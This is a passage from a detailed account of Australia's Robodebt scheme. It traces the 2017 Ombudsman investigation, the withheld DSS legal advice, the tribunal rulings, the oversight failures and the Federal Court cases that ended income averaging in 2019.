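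But the result would have depended on what DHS told the lawyers. The Australian Government Solicitor was already independent of both departments, and it raised no objection because it was considering whether the government had the power to spend the money. If someone had asked it in March whether the scheme complied with social security law, and had given it only the budget proposal, it would have read that DHS would not change how it assessed income and might well have found nothing wrong. If it had been given the January draft, which described income smoothing, it would probably have answered very differently.

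An independent lawyer would therefore have needed to see the advice DSS already had and how DHS planned to calculate a debt, preferably with a worked example. The Ombudsman had similar difficulties in 2017, when DSS handed over the 2014 advice without the instructions its lawyer had based it on.

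## Australia, 2017: the Ombudsman's investigation

The Commonwealth Ombudsman received 331 complaints about Robodebt debts between November 2016 and March 2017, according to an answer to a parliamentary question. The office began questioning DHS before Christmas 2016 and soon asked about the law as well as the software.

On 22 December 2016 an investigator asked DHS how it had considered the new system's effect on the accuracy of debts. DHS staff demonstrated the system to the Ombudsman's office on 6 January. They said they had automated the calculation without changing the method, and that averaging was not new. Louise Macleod, a senior official there, recorded that DHS would send the legal provision it believed allowed averaging, and that one of her staff would seek clarification of the legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's report quotes these notes and many of the emails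 that followed.

On 11 January, Macleod notified the heads of DHS and DSS and their ministers of an own motion investigation. Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, led it until he published his report on 10 April.

### The scoping meeting of 16 January

DSS already had an answer to Macleod's legal question. On Sunday 15 January Emma-Kate McGuirk, a DSS official, emailed the 2014 DSS advice to colleagues who included Serena Wilson, the deputy secretary, and Catherine Halbert, a manager who had taken over welfare compliance policy in December. Murray Kimber, who had handled the matter in 2015, replied mainly from memory, because he had thrown away his notebooks when he changed jobs. He wrote that DHS had presented a revised proposal in February 2015 and said it would not change how it assessed income.

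That afternoon, DHS officials told the DSS group by phone that DHS used averaging only as a last resort. Wilson testified that this surprised her, because she thought DHS had accepted DSS's objections to averaging in 2015.

The next morning she was the most senior official at an hour-long meeting with the Ombudsman's staff to discuss the scope of the investigation. McGuirk's notes show that the staff asked which legal provisions DHS had used. The Royal Commission later found that neither Wilson nor Halbert told the staff about the 2014 advice. A DHS official at the meeting told Malisa Golightly, the DHS deputy secretary, that the Ombudsman's staff were comfortable with the policy and would focus on how DHS had carried it out.

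### The new legal advice of 24 January

McGuirk phoned Anne Pulford, a DSS lawyer, the same day. Pulford recalled McGuirk saying that the department needed a legal justification for raising a debt from whatever income information it had when nothing better was available. By 3.46 p.m. Pulford had told her supervisor that "we can make an argument to support the position discussed". McGuirk did not send the question in writing until two days later. On 19 January DSS staff wrote in notes for the head of their department that senior officials were comfortable that the process was lawful. Pulford had not yet delivered her advice, although McGuirk testified that she had heard its likely conclusion.

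McGuirk asked in writing whether DHS could lawfully use averaging as a last resort to determine a debt if the person had not said when they earned the money. Pulford answered yes on 24 January, after a second lawyer had agreed. She stressed that her advice was general and that she did not know the source of the information or the period it covered. She wrote that the department had to consider whether the available information cast enough doubt on a person's payments "to justify taking action".

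"Taking action" could mean asking someone for payslips or sending them a bill. An unexplained mismatch in the records is a good reason to ask for payslips, but it does not establish what the person earned in a given fortnight. McGuirk had asked about determining a debt, but Pulford's reasoning supported only asking for payslips. The Royal Commission considered the advice incorrect and thought pressure on Pulford had influenced it.

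### "Effectively co-write the report"

On 20 January DHS also gave the Ombudsman's office the minute of 12 February 2015, in which it had told Scott Morrison that DSS thought the scheme needed new legislation. Four days later it sent some of its own legal advice, which covered the online process but not the use of averaged income.

On 30 January Macleod sent DHS an outline of the Ombudsman's report and invited comments. Michael Robinson, a DHS manager, told colleagues that this was a great opportunity to "effectively co-write the report". He said the Ombudsman's staff were short of time, so they could copy and paste DHS's wording wherever the two sides broadly agreed. Another senior official, Jonathan Hutson, hoped to "take out problem areas", particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness. Golightly complained that the outline relied on newspaper stories and went beyond the Ombudsman's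 remit.

An agency can properly correct factual errors before publication, and DHS staff knew the system better than the investigators did. But Hutson wanted to remove criticism as well as mistakes, and DHS was offering text before the Ombudsman's staff had written their own. It is unclear how much of DHS's wording they used.

At a meeting on 3 February, DHS agreed to supply any legal advice that DHS itself thought would be useful to the investigation. Two weeks later, its staff were preparing to send the same documents again.

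### Two requests to DSS

On 19 February, Macleod asked DSS what authority DHS had for averaging and requested any legal advice DSS had received about it, "either in the past or in the context of the OCI".

Robert Hurman, the DSS official handling the request, planned to send only Pulford's new advice. Pulford then found the 2014 advice and told him the request covered it too. Hurman argued that Macleod was interested only in averaging as a last resort, but Pulford's manager sided with her, and on 22 February he agreed to send both. At his request, Pulford wrote a short explanation of why the two were consistent. She said the 2014 advice described how to calculate an accurate debt from full information, while the 2017 advice dealt with what the department could do without full information.

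At 11 a.m. on 23 February Hurman circulated a draft reply that enclosed both the 2014 and the 2017 advice. At 3.35 p.m. Halbert's assistant sent Wilson a version with only the 2017 advice. Wilson answered "Thanks – fine to go", and DSS sent it to Macleod at 4.21 p.m. Pulford wrote a few days later that she understood someone at deputy secretary level had decided to leave out the 2014 advice.

On 24 February, less than a week after the omission, Macleod wrote to DSS again and quoted its objection from page 10 of the 2015 minute. She asked for the advice behind the objection, and any related notes, documents or emails, by 1 March.

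DSS now had to explain why it had objected to averaging in early 2015 and then stopped objecting. Halbert asked the department's chief lawyer for advice that would explain the change. Pulford told Hurman that DSS's policy officials had become more comfortable with averaging, but that this was not "a change in the legal position".

Hurman wrote in his first draft that, after so much time, it was unclear whether DSS had misunderstood the proposal in 2014 or DHS had later amended it. Halbert thought this was not quite right. She believed that DHS had adjusted the process and that DSS had also come to understand it better. A colleague rewrote the draft to match her account and removed the statement that the matter was unclear. Wilson asked only for "smoothing" to be changed to "apportioning".

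DSS sent the reply on the afternoon of 1 March, with the 2014 and 2017 advice combined in one document. It told Macleod that the earlier advice was about an early version of the proposal and that DHS had since made changes to meet DSS's concerns. It said DHS now averaged income only if it had no other information and had tried to get some from the person.

DHS had always intended to average the income of people who failed to respond. DSS did not enclose the instructions for the 2014 legal advice. According to the Royal Commission, those instructions would have shown that the lawyer had been considering essentially the scheme DHS later introduced.

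### What the Ombudsman's office could have done

From 1 March the Ombudsman's office had both the minute and the 2014 DSS advice. It published its report 40 days later.

The office also had grounds to doubt DSS's explanation. Its investigators knew that DHS had stopped using its legal powers to get pay records from employers, so in many cases better information may have existed that DHS had chosen not to collect. They could also see that Pulford had given her 2017 advice without details of how the scheme worked.

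Macleod's requests had so far been informal. Pulford had warned her colleagues on 22 February that the Ombudsman could issue a formal notice, which would leave DSS very few grounds for withholding anything. The Ombudsman could have used such a notice to demand the 2014 instructions and DSS's written objections of January 2015. Asking for any record of DHS changing how it used averaging would have been particularly revealing, because DSS officials had already looked for an explanation and found little beyond Kimber's recollections.

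Glenn could also have sought outside legal advice, for instance from the Australian Government Solicitor. His staff could have supplied the 2014 advice and real examples of how DHS calculated debts.

The Ombudsman could also have recommended that the departments settle the question of the scheme's legality themselves, by obtaining independent advice or bringing a test case. The recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme also mention powers in the Ombudsman Act to refer matters to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal or recommend that an agency do so. DHS could have rejected a recommendation, but it would then have had to defend the scheme's legality in public.

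The easiest step for Glenn would have been to publish what the staff had already written. The Canberra Times reported that a draft of the report contained a passage about the legality of averaging and that he left it out.

### The report of 10 April

In *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), the acting Ombudsman criticised DHS for sending letters that omitted the compliance helpline number and did not explain averaging. The report also found that staff had lacked training and that DHS had launched the system too quickly and without enough testing. DHS expected to carry out about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17.

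Five of the complaints he described show how far a debt could fall once DHS had better information:

| Person | What happened before DHS raised the debt | First debt | Debt after reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms B | DHS wrote to her parents' address, where she no longer lived | $1,441.64 | $267.51 |
| Ms D | She had payslips but could not work out how to enter her fortnightly pay | $2,203.24 | $332.21 |
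| Ms G | She did not see the letters in her online account in time | $2,914.20 | $610.07 |
| Mr S | He confirmed the annual total because it was correct | $3,777.43 | $0 |
| Ms H | Tax records showed a full year's work, but she said she had left in November | $5,874.53 | $0 |

Together these debts fell from about $16,200 to $1,200. The five people had all complained, so their cases cannot show how often DHS got debts wrong. When the Ombudsman's staff asked how many debts were likely to be too high or too low, DHS replied that it had done no modelling. Glenn suggested that DHS test a sizeable sample.

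Yet Glenn also wrote that he was satisfied the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS". This is a weak standard, because the person in the earlier worked example, who owed nothing, would have an "accurate" debt of $2,600 if DHS knew only their annual income. He added that incomplete information could affect the amount, but a reader looking for reassurance could easily stop before that.

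Glenn also objected to critics who described about 20% of cases as errors. In those cases DHS had asked someone about a mismatch, accepted the explanation and raised no debt. He was right that this was not an error rate for debts, but the figure also did not show whether the debts DHS raised in the other 80% of cases were correct.

Glenn's eight recommendations covered the 10% recovery fee that DHS added to many debts, its letters and online messages, help with collecting evidence, staff training, vulnerable people, and an evaluation before any expansion. He wanted DHS to tell people that averaging might produce a less accurate debt, especially if their income varied. He did not recommend that DHS suspend averaging while it established whether the method was lawful. He cited the minute of 12 February 2015 as a source for when DHS had proposed the scheme, but did not mention there that the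 minute also recorded DSS's legal objection.

### How ministers and DHS used it

Accounts published that day drew very different conclusions from the report. The statement from Glenn's office, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017), emphasised problems with usability, transparency and planning. The Register's *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt recovery system* (2017) reported that the system could assess debts correctly but that DHS had known of its flaws and done little about them. Easton (2017), in *Centrelink's debt recovery system*, took Glenn to mean that DHS had not met the requirements of administrative law.

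Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, tweeted that the report "shows system calculates debt accurately" and that the government would adopt the recommendations to improve usability (Junkee's *An Independent Report Has Slammed Centrelink's "Deficient" Robo-Debt System*). He left out Glenn's qualification about the information available. Senator Rachel Siewert called the report "carefully worded" and pointed out that DHS was still averaging irregular incomes (Australian Greens' *Ombudsman report shows huge flaws remain with automated debt recovery system*, 2017).

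The NACC says the scheme was paused in January 2017 and resumed after the Ombudsman's report. Siewert's comment suggests that some averaging continued during the pause. According to The New Daily (2024), Gordon de Brouwer, the public service commissioner, later found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of DHS, had caused averaging to resume in August 2017 when she knew or ought to have known that the debts might be inaccurate.

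DHS remained nervous about what the Ombudsman's office might say. Macleod was due to speak about the scheme at an administrative law conference in July. Golightly suggested that Hutson call the office and try to persuade it that "further negativity" would not help anyone. At the conference, the barrister Peter Hanks criticised Glenn's report for not questioning whether the scheme complied with social security law. A DHS lawyer in the audience emailed the criticism to his chief counsel while Hanks was speaking.

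### "More harm than good"

The Royal Commission concluded in 2023 that the investigation "did more harm than good" because it gave the scheme's supporters "a shield against criticism". The Commission found at least seven reasons why Glenn should have doubted that averaging was lawful. Above all, DSS's legal advice had not convinced his own staff.

Glenn told the Commission that he could not decide whether averaging was lawful, so he chose not to comment on it. His team was concerned, he said, but "we couldn't land a crisp, contrary view". As an ombudsman rather than a judge, Glenn had good reason not to declare a government scheme unlawful without being sure, but he could have written that the legal position was uncertain, explained why, and asked the government to resolve it. The Canberra Times reported the Commission's view that his uncertainty should not have stopped him from keeping the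 draft passage.

Glenn's silence on the scheme's legality was also easy to mistake for approval. He gave evidence that he had chosen not to comment on it, but in its 2026 summary of events, the NACC says the Ombudsman determined that the scheme was "operating consistently with legislative and policy requirements".

Whether the harm outweighed the good is harder to judge. The investigation contributed to clearer letters, a more visible helpline and an end to automatic recovery fees for people who responded to DHS. Some people will have avoided a false debt as a result. A report that questioned the scheme's legality might have achieved much more, although ministers would have been free to ignore it. At a minimum, Tudge would have found it harder to cite the Ombudsman in the scheme's defence.

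### The findings on Wilson, Halbert and Campbell

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had "intentionally misled or attempted to mislead the Ombudsman" in both replies. She had left the 2014 advice out of the first reply and, in the second, had approved three statements she knew were misleading: that DHS had revised its use of averaging, that DSS had dropped its demand for legislation as a result, and that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal.

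Her own evidence is the best support for this. She said she had believed in 2015 that DHS would not average at all. If so, she knew in March 2017 that DSS had never agreed to a revised form of averaging, although Macleod was told in the reply that it had. She also accepted that she had probably removed the 2014 advice from the first reply.

The NACC called this serious corrupt conduct but, as with Mark Withnell, did not refer her for prosecution. A criminal court could not use the evidence she gave to the NACC's investigation, and without it the NACC thought a jury could reasonably doubt that she had removed the advice or known that the statements were misleading. The Royal Commission had also accused her of deliberately withholding the instructions for the 2014 advice and of keeping quiet at the scoping meeting, but neither accusation appears in the NACC's conclusion.

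Wilson's conduct only partly explains the Ombudsman's failure. In her second reply she gave the office a false explanation, but she also enclosed the advice that cast doubt on the scheme, and its staff remained unconvinced. Parliament has since strengthened officials' duty to assist the Ombudsman. Such a duty might have led Wilson to reply more honestly, but Glenn would still have had to decide whether to publish his doubts.

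The Royal Commission had also accused Halbert of knowingly misleading the Ombudsman. The NACC cleared her of corrupt conduct, and the evidence in its report points to an honest mistake. Halbert had played no part in the early 2015 decision to stop objecting. When she took over the subject, she tried to find out what had happened, but Paul McBride, who had attended the February 2015 meeting with DHS, told her he could not remember. She relied on Kimber's account, which was based on the false assurance DHS had given him at that meeting. When she corrected Hurman's draft, she told him that the explanation was true and offered to speak to the Ombudsman's office herself. She can fairly be criticised for replacing Hurman's uncertainty with a more definite account, but she appears to have believed it.

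The Royal Commission thought Campbell had been knowingly involved in misleading cabinet in 2015, had told staff in January 2017 to stop work on a request for legal advice, and had later told consultants not to deliver a report. It believed she did the last two to keep the scheme's unlawfulness from the Ombudsman. The NACC concluded that she had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It found no document from the consulting firm that recorded an instruction or decision to abandon the report.

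However, De Brouwer's separate inquiry found that Campbell had breached her duties as a public servant 12 times, according to The New Daily. The breaches included failing to seek legal advice, failing to respond adequately to public criticism, and creating a culture that prevented scrutiny. Officials can fail in these ways without the dishonesty or improper purpose that the NACC found in Wilson's case.

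### The PwC report that DHS never received

The consultants were from PwC, which DHS hired in February 2017 to review how it handled compliance and fraud. The contract was worth $853,859 before tax and required a final report. In the proposal, PwC said it would examine the legal basis for DHS's compliance rules, but according to the NACC, the work did not cover whether averaging produced correct debts. DHS had asked PwC to remove references to debt from the proposal. A PwC partner explained that the firm was reviewing how DHS investigated mismatches, not how it collected money.

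The work soon shifted towards raising revenue. On 9 March a DHS manager wrote that Golightly wanted to know how to "increase revenue while minimising outlays" within weeks, and that the pressure came from Campbell and the minister. PwC's staff noted that DHS expected to fall well short of its savings targets, and they developed new criteria for selecting the people most likely to owe money.

PwC staff were circulating a draft of their final report on 10 April, the day Glenn published his report. Work continued into June, and according to the Royal Commission the draft was substantially complete by then. DHS paid the rest of the fee without receiving the final report.

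DHS may have had an innocent reason for not collecting PwC's report. Jason McNamara, the DHS manager in charge of the project, testified that he had wanted extra staff to solve problems and had little interest in written reports. Paying for a report and not collecting it was still poor practice. A finished version would have given the Ombudsman or a Senate committee something specific to request, though it probably would not have exposed the legal problem, because PwC was not checking the averaging.

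### The follow-up report of 2019

In September 2017 the Ombudsman's office began checking whether the departments had carried out Glenn's recommendations. Michael Manthorpe, by then Ombudsman, published the results 19 months later in *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising and Recovery System* (Manthorpe, 2019). He limited the report to the 2017 recommendations, none of which had asked DHS to establish that averaging was lawful. In a statement, he said he was pleased that his office had found "significant progress" (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2019).

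DHS had made some progress. It now tried to make sure people had received its first letter, and phoned them at least twice before raising a debt without their participation. The share of debts carrying a recovery fee had fallen from about 71% to 37%.

DHS wrote to 114,653 people to tell them they could ask for a review of their debt, including any recovery fee. Only 4,857 contacted the department, and 707 asked for a review. DHS used ordinary post or email, so it could not tell how many had seen the letter. Manthorpe thought DHS had interpreted the recommendation too narrowly but still counted it as met.

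He also reported that DHS was reducing or cancelling about 8% of debts after people contacted it, down from about 16%. He took this as a sign that DHS was less likely to demand too much. But the rate did not include false debts that people never contacted DHS about, and DHS was most likely to average the incomes of people who did not respond.

Under the scheme, 136,722 reviews ended in a debt between July 2016 and January 2017. Another 253,394 did so between February 2017 and October 2018, and for much of that period the Ombudsman's office was investigating or checking on progress. Both totals include debts that DHS calculated from payslips or other records as well as those it calculated from averages.

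Manthorpe found that DHS had still not met Glenn's recommendation to explain averaging clearly in its first letter. In a letter used until September 2018, DHS told people that it might apply the tax office's figures to their record, which could result in a debt. It did not tell them that it would average their income or that averaging could make the debt too high. Manthorpe made four more recommendations, mainly about clearer information, and DHS agreed to them.

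## Australia, 2017 to 2019: tribunal rulings, government lawyers, auditors and the court case that ended Robodebt

On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who served on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal for almost 40 years, ruled that averaging could not prove that someone owed a debt. Richard Glenn's report, published a month later, left that legal question open. DHS accepted Carney's ruling for the one person concerned but went on averaging other people's incomes for another 32 months.

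### What the tribunal decided

The tribunal heard benefit appeals in two tiers. First-tier members overturned some averaged debts in 2016 and 2017, according to the Attorney-General's Department's summary of the Royal Commission's report. The debt in Carney's case was $7,452. The woman had not kept her payslips and said she had been out of work for some of the period. DHS had gathered no evidence of its own.

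Carney ruled that averaging did not prove the overpayment or its size, citing a "lack of sufficient strength of evidence" and "simple mathematics". He wrote that the tax office's figure at best raised enough doubt to justify an inquiry. He told DHS to recalculate the debt from fortnightly pay records, which it had the legal power to obtain. Andrew Whitecross of DSS had made much the same point to DHS two years earlier.

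DHS could have appealed to the second tier. On 24 March one of its lawyers advised against this on a form that the National Anti-Corruption Commission has reproduced. He indicated that Carney had made no error of law and that the case involved no important legal or policy principle. These answers seem inconsistent, because if Carney was right about the law, DHS had no basis for any debt that rested on averaging alone. A later summary for DHS's chief lawyer added that the second tier "would not decide differently".

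That same week DHS lost two more cases, and one official warned that leaving the first of them unchallenged would "open up Pandora's box". Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the appeals branch, had not heard of Carney's ruling until a colleague sent it to her on 27 March. Her staff were tracking only debts from the online system, and the debt in Carney's case came from the earlier manual version. By 19 April they had counted ten defeats over online debts. Bundy wrote to colleagues that "if we aren't appealing then we are accepting the decision is correct".

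She drew the right conclusion but did not follow it up. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), she later admitted that she had never read Carney's ruling. The Royal Commission blamed a culture at DHS that discouraged officials from thinking critically about such challenges.

### How DHS could lose and carry on

The first tier did not publish its decisions, so people with similar debts could not cite them. DHS did not tell other tribunal members about the rulings or its decision not to appeal them, so members kept reaching different conclusions. DHS then used the disagreement as a reason to reject Carney's reasoning. The Royal Commission found that DHS's failure to inform members breached the government's duty to act as a "model litigant", which includes helping a tribunal reach the right decision. The government disputed that finding.

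An appeal to the second tier would have made the cases public (The Canberra Times, *Like reading your own obituary*). Carney testified that DHS normally "rapidly appealed" when a major policy was at stake (The New Daily, *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt*, 2023). The government did start an appeal against one decision, made on 4 May 2018, but DSS dropped it after a lawyer had noted that it would make the question of legality public and undermine the "whole approach".

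One explanation for the lack of appeals was that officials wanted to spare people who had already won. The Royal Commission thought "one is entitled to be cynical" about this explanation. Sparing someone an appeal is a respectable aim, but the government could have done that and still applied the ruling to everyone else.

A second ruling by Carney, on 7 September 2017, shows how much people could lose by not appealing. A man who had worked for eight employers had received a demand for $9,342. When DHS recalculated the debt as Carney directed, it came to $551.19, and he got $5,730.81 back. In the financial years from 2017–18 to 2019–20, DHS still used averaging in 52% to 66% of debt calculations.

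The tribunal's members ruled freely against the government in these cases, although Bill Shorten, a minister in the government that set up the Royal Commission, told parliament that earlier governments had "effectively neutered" the tribunal (Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*). DHS, however, kept the rulings from having any wider effect. The tribunal could have made that harder by publishing important decisions without the applicants' names, and the Royal Commission saw no obvious reason why it had not.

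Carney made his argument public in an academic article in April 2018. DHS told journalists that it "strongly refutes" any claim that it had acted inconsistently with the law.

### DHS's chief lawyer

DHS had no legal advice on its use of averaging in Robodebt when its acting head asked for some on 6 January 2017. Its lawyers drafted arguments in favour of averaging. One lawyer also recommended getting advice from outside the department, but that recommendation was missing from the version that probably reached Annette Musolino, the chief counsel.

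On Saturday 21 January Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary responsible for the scheme, asked Musolino for quick advice. Golightly wanted to be ready but "not scare the horses", so she did not think DHS needed formal outside advice yet. Musolino replied that nobody had reviewed the whole process. On Monday Musolino recommended such a review to Jonathan Hutson, another deputy secretary, and listed seven questions for it. The fourth was whether DHS could lawfully average income when it had no other information. Musolino did not copy in Golightly, who decided against the review. Musolino later said she would not have been brave enough to confront Golightly.

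That July, nine DHS officers registered for the conference where the barrister Peter Hanks attacked the scheme's legal basis. Hanks suggested that somebody test it in the Federal Court. Musolino sent a summary to Kathryn Campbell, then head of DHS, commenting that "none of the criticisms are new". Campbell replied, "Noted Thanks".

Renee Leon, who took over from Campbell in October 2017, asked more questions. When she heard about the man with eight employers, she wrote, "Did we make an error?" Musolino answered on 6 March 2018 that DHS had not, and that averaging was "defensible and reasonable", though more vulnerable to challenge. After Carney's article appeared, Leon asked whether the department was confident of its legal position. Musolino said it was, because a long-standing principle allowed decision-makers to rely on the best available evidence.

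No such principle exists. Officials may sometimes decide on the material in front of them, but that material must still be able to prove the debt. The Royal Commission found that Musolino had dishonestly held back proper advice in 2017 because senior executives did not want it. It also found that she had dishonestly overstated the legal case to Leon in 2018 because she feared her earlier failure would be exposed.

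The NACC disagreed and cleared Musolino of corrupt conduct. It found that she was not a specialist in social security law and had taken the supposed principle from the branch that advised her. Leon, an experienced government lawyer, did not spot the mistake either. In June 2018 Musolino had also proposed inviting the Ombudsman to examine the scheme again, which she is unlikely to have done if she was hiding its illegality.

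That proposal and the email to Hutson make the NACC's conclusion on dishonesty the more convincing one. The NACC was not judging whether she had done her job well, however, and it was generous to her about what she could conclude from the Ombudsman's position. It wrote that he had accepted DSS's view "with full knowledge" of Carney's first ruling. But it appeared to the Royal Commission that he had not known of the tribunal decisions, and he had avoided commenting on the law.

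Musolino was also reassured by a letter printed in Glenn's report from Finn Pratt, the head of DSS, stating that the scheme met legislative requirements. Pratt had not known about his department's 2014 advice and had not asked whether any existed. Glenn gave Pratt's assurance substantial weight, DHS then treated Glenn's report as confirmation, and each of them relied on someone else to have checked the law.

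### The office that should have heard about it

Australian government agencies must report significant legal issues to the Attorney-General or to the Office of Legal Services Coordination. The office contacted DHS about Robodebt in the first week of January 2017. By 13 January its staff had drafted an email asking for a report. Sara Samios, an official there, said she instead telephoned Musolino some time after 20 January, and that Musolino told her there were no legal issues to report.

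Neither woman made a note of the call, and Musolino did not remember it. The NACC considered it "at best possible" that the conversation had taken place. Either way, the office did not pursue the matter and had no further contact with DHS about Robodebt for more than two years.

The office had no power to compel a report, and DHS might have given the same answer in writing. But it could also have asked DSS, which was responsible for the law and would have found it hard to deny having any advice. The Royal Commission thought the scheme might have ended earlier if the departments had reported the issue in early 2017.

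### The Clayton Utz draft

DSS obtained outside advice in 2018 because Kristin Lumley, an assistant director, persisted. She had doubted the legality of averaging since early 2017. Carney's article strengthened her doubts, but her superiors refused her request for outside advice. In July 2018 Allyson Essex, a more senior manager who had come to share her concerns, authorised it.

The law firm Clayton Utz sent DSS a draft on 14 August. Its lawyers concluded that the legislation did not allow DHS to base a debt on averaged income alone. On 11 September Essex agreed that staff should prepare a submission to the minister. By December this had not happened, and Lumley, who had compiled a folder of all the legal advice on Robodebt, was asking what had become of it.

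Essex said she had told two senior colleagues about the draft. Both denied it, and the Royal Commission believed them. It suggested she may have "dithered" because the advice would be so awkward for Campbell, who by then ran DSS. DSS paid the firm's invoice without asking for a final version. Its legal unit let the officials who had requested advice decide what to do with it, which was apparently normal in the public service.

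DSS should also have taken reasonable steps to share the advice with DHS, under government rules on legal advice that matters to another agency. Leon had asked Musolino about this question a few months earlier. The Ombudsman's office was checking on DHS's progress at the time and could also have used the draft. DHS continued to raise debts by averaging for 15 months after the draft arrived.

### The privacy regulator

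The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner was responsible for privacy law, which applied to the transfer of tax records that Robodebt depended on, but it could not rule on social security law. It received $4.7 million over four years to oversee the privacy risks of a related data-matching measure. It used this funding to carry out six assessments, three of them relevant to Robodebt.

The commissioner could not demand documents or issue binding orders in an assessment. A formal investigation would have allowed both, but the commissioner preferred to encourage agencies to comply voluntarily. This often makes sense for a regulator with many agencies to supervise. By 2017, however, the scheme had drawn wide public criticism, and the Royal Commission later called the commissioner's response "too muted" and the assessments "of little real consequence".

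A formal investigation could have examined several problems with how DHS and the tax office handled data. DHS should have destroyed old matched data under a 2004 protocol, but it kept the data and used them as the basis of its plan to pursue some 860,000 old mismatches. The official guidelines called for a decision on each match within 90 days. Because they were voluntary, a breach was not automatically illegal, but the Royal Commission also found possible breaches of the Privacy Act and a serious question about whether the tax office had disclosed the information lawfully.

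An order against using these records could have halted much of Robodebt without anyone deciding whether averaging was lawful. The privacy regulator chose to conduct assessments instead, which was one of the larger missed opportunities to stop the scheme. Both people who had served as commissioner declined to give evidence to the Royal Commission.

### The audit office and the Senate

The Australian National Audit Office and a Senate committee were examining DHS's compliance work in early 2017. The audit covered how the departments planned, ran and reported on budget measures against fraud and overpayment, not whether averaging was lawful. Parliamentary privilege restricts how other inquiries can use material from the audit and the committee, so the Royal Commission wrote little about either.

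The auditors could damage the scheme without ruling on its legality, because its finances were poor. The budget forecasts for 2014–15 to 2021–22 put savings at $4.772 billion. The Royal Commission estimated actual savings of $406 million, against costs of $971 million, a net loss of about $565 million. The costs include winding up the scheme, but by 2017 DHS already expected to miss its savings targets.

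The Senate committee went further than the Ombudsman, recommending in June 2017 that the scheme be suspended until the government had made it procedurally fair, but the government continued it. The committee could question officials, but it needed to know what to ask. Musolino requested copies of the tribunal cases DHS had lost to prepare for her evidence on 18 May. That morning she received a summary, which recorded that Carney had found averaging insufficient and that DHS had no grounds for appeal. A senator who knew of the summary could have asked for it and made the rulings public.

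In 2016, Parliament made the scheme harsher by passing a law that removed the six-year limit on recovering benefit debts and allowed the government to stop some people with debts from leaving the country.

### Ministers in defence of the scheme

Christian Porter, the social services minister, was one of four ministers who had particular opportunities to ask for the legal advice. He also stood in for Alan Tudge at human services around the new year of 2017. He knew the scheme averaged incomes, but he assumed the cabinet process had dealt with legality, although he had not seen what cabinet had been told. The Royal Commission thought he should at least have ordered DSS to show him any advice it held.

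Tudge asked DHS for a lot of information and made real improvements, including a manual step before the system averaged anyone's income. DHS did not always give him accurate answers. He believed the cabinet decision bound him to keep the scheme's main features, but he could have taken the problems to a more senior minister. Instead, he used the media to share information about people on benefits in order to discourage criticism, which the Royal Commission called an abuse of power. By July 2017 he knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families saw the scheme as a factor, but he did not order a full review.

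Michael Keenan replaced Tudge in December 2017. DHS told him that the scheme's legal basis was "sound" and that the Ombudsman had endorsed its ability to calculate debts accurately. Keenan relied on the Ombudsman's report, but if he had read it closely, he would have seen that Glenn's conclusions were more limited. In June 2018 he approved travel bans against people with Robodebt debts and commented, "We can go harder with this measure."

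According to the Royal Commission, Stuart Robert, the minister from 2019, learned on 4 July that government lawyers had serious doubts about averaging. In public he defended the accuracy of the debts with statistics he knew could not be right. He said cabinet solidarity required it. That convention obliges ministers to support government policy, but the Royal Commission pointed out that it does not oblige them to make false statements of fact.

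### Masterton v the government

The doubts Robert heard about arose from a lawsuit. On 4 February 2019 Madeleine Masterton, with help from Victoria Legal Aid, asked the Federal Court to review her debt. Five days later DHS recalculated it. A government that cancels or reduces a disputed debt can argue that little is left for the court to decide. The Royal Commission concluded that the government had used its powers to try to frustrate Masterton's case.

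The lawsuit also affected the Ombudsman's follow-up report. The draft Michael Manthorpe sent to Leon in February had a section on whether the scheme was lawful. The evidence suggests that on 7 March Leon agreed to seek full legal advice on the government's prospects against Masterton. The next day she wrote to Manthorpe that the legal position was "not uncertain" and that his comments might influence the court. On 13 March he removed the section.

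Two weeks later the Australian Government Solicitor advised in draft that Masterton had good prospects of success. Two days after that, Leon received Manthorpe's final text before publication and did not tell him that her assurance had been wrong. The Royal Commission called her statements to him misleading. Musolino had assured her that the scheme was legal, which partly excuses her earlier confidence, but she had no good reason not to correct what she had told Manthorpe once she had read the new advice.

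### The Solicitor-General and the Amato orders

The draft recommended asking a senior barrister, perhaps the Solicitor-General, for an opinion before deciding what to do about the whole scheme. DHS took about five months to send the Solicitor-General the papers. Meanwhile, Victoria Legal Aid brought a second case on 6 June, for Deanna Amato. The government again tried to avoid a ruling on averaging.

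| Date in 2019 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 February | Masterton files her case |
| 27 March | Government lawyers advise that she has good prospects |
| 6 June | Amato files her case |
| 24 September | Services Australia, formerly DHS, receives the Solicitor-General's opinion |
| 29 October | Robert learns of the opinion |
| 7 November | DSS receives it |
| 19 November | Robert announces the end of debts based on averaging alone |
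| 27 November | The Federal Court makes orders in Amato's case |

Leon testified that when she told Robert about the opinion, he replied that "legal advice is just advice". Robert did not recall the conversation. He said that on 8 November he instructed her to stop using the tax data to raise debts. Leon said that when she suggested apologising that day, he answered that the government would "double down". The Royal Commission accepted that he probably used those words, but took them to mean that he would look for other ways to recover debts without admitting a mistake. The evidence does not suggest that he rejected the opinion.

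On 11 October the government's barristers advised that it had no properly arguable defence to Amato's claim and should make every effort to settle. The court's orders of 27 November therefore set out terms both sides had agreed. The court declared the demand against Amato invalid because averaged tax data was not enough for an official to conclude that she owed the debt.

The Australian Government's *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* says the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful. The court's orders did imply this, but no judge decided the question after hearing both sides argue it. The government had stopped relying on averaging alone eight days before the orders, on its own lawyers' advice.

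### Why it took a lawsuit, and why nobody sued sooner

DHS had been able to leave advice in draft, ignore recommendations and limit the effect of a tribunal defeat to one person, but it could not handle a Federal Court claim in the same way. Government lawyers had to work out whether they could defend averaging, and a judge could rule on it publicly, with consequences for everyone whose debt was based on it. DHS could try to make Masterton's case pointless by changing her debt, but someone else could then sue, as Amato did.

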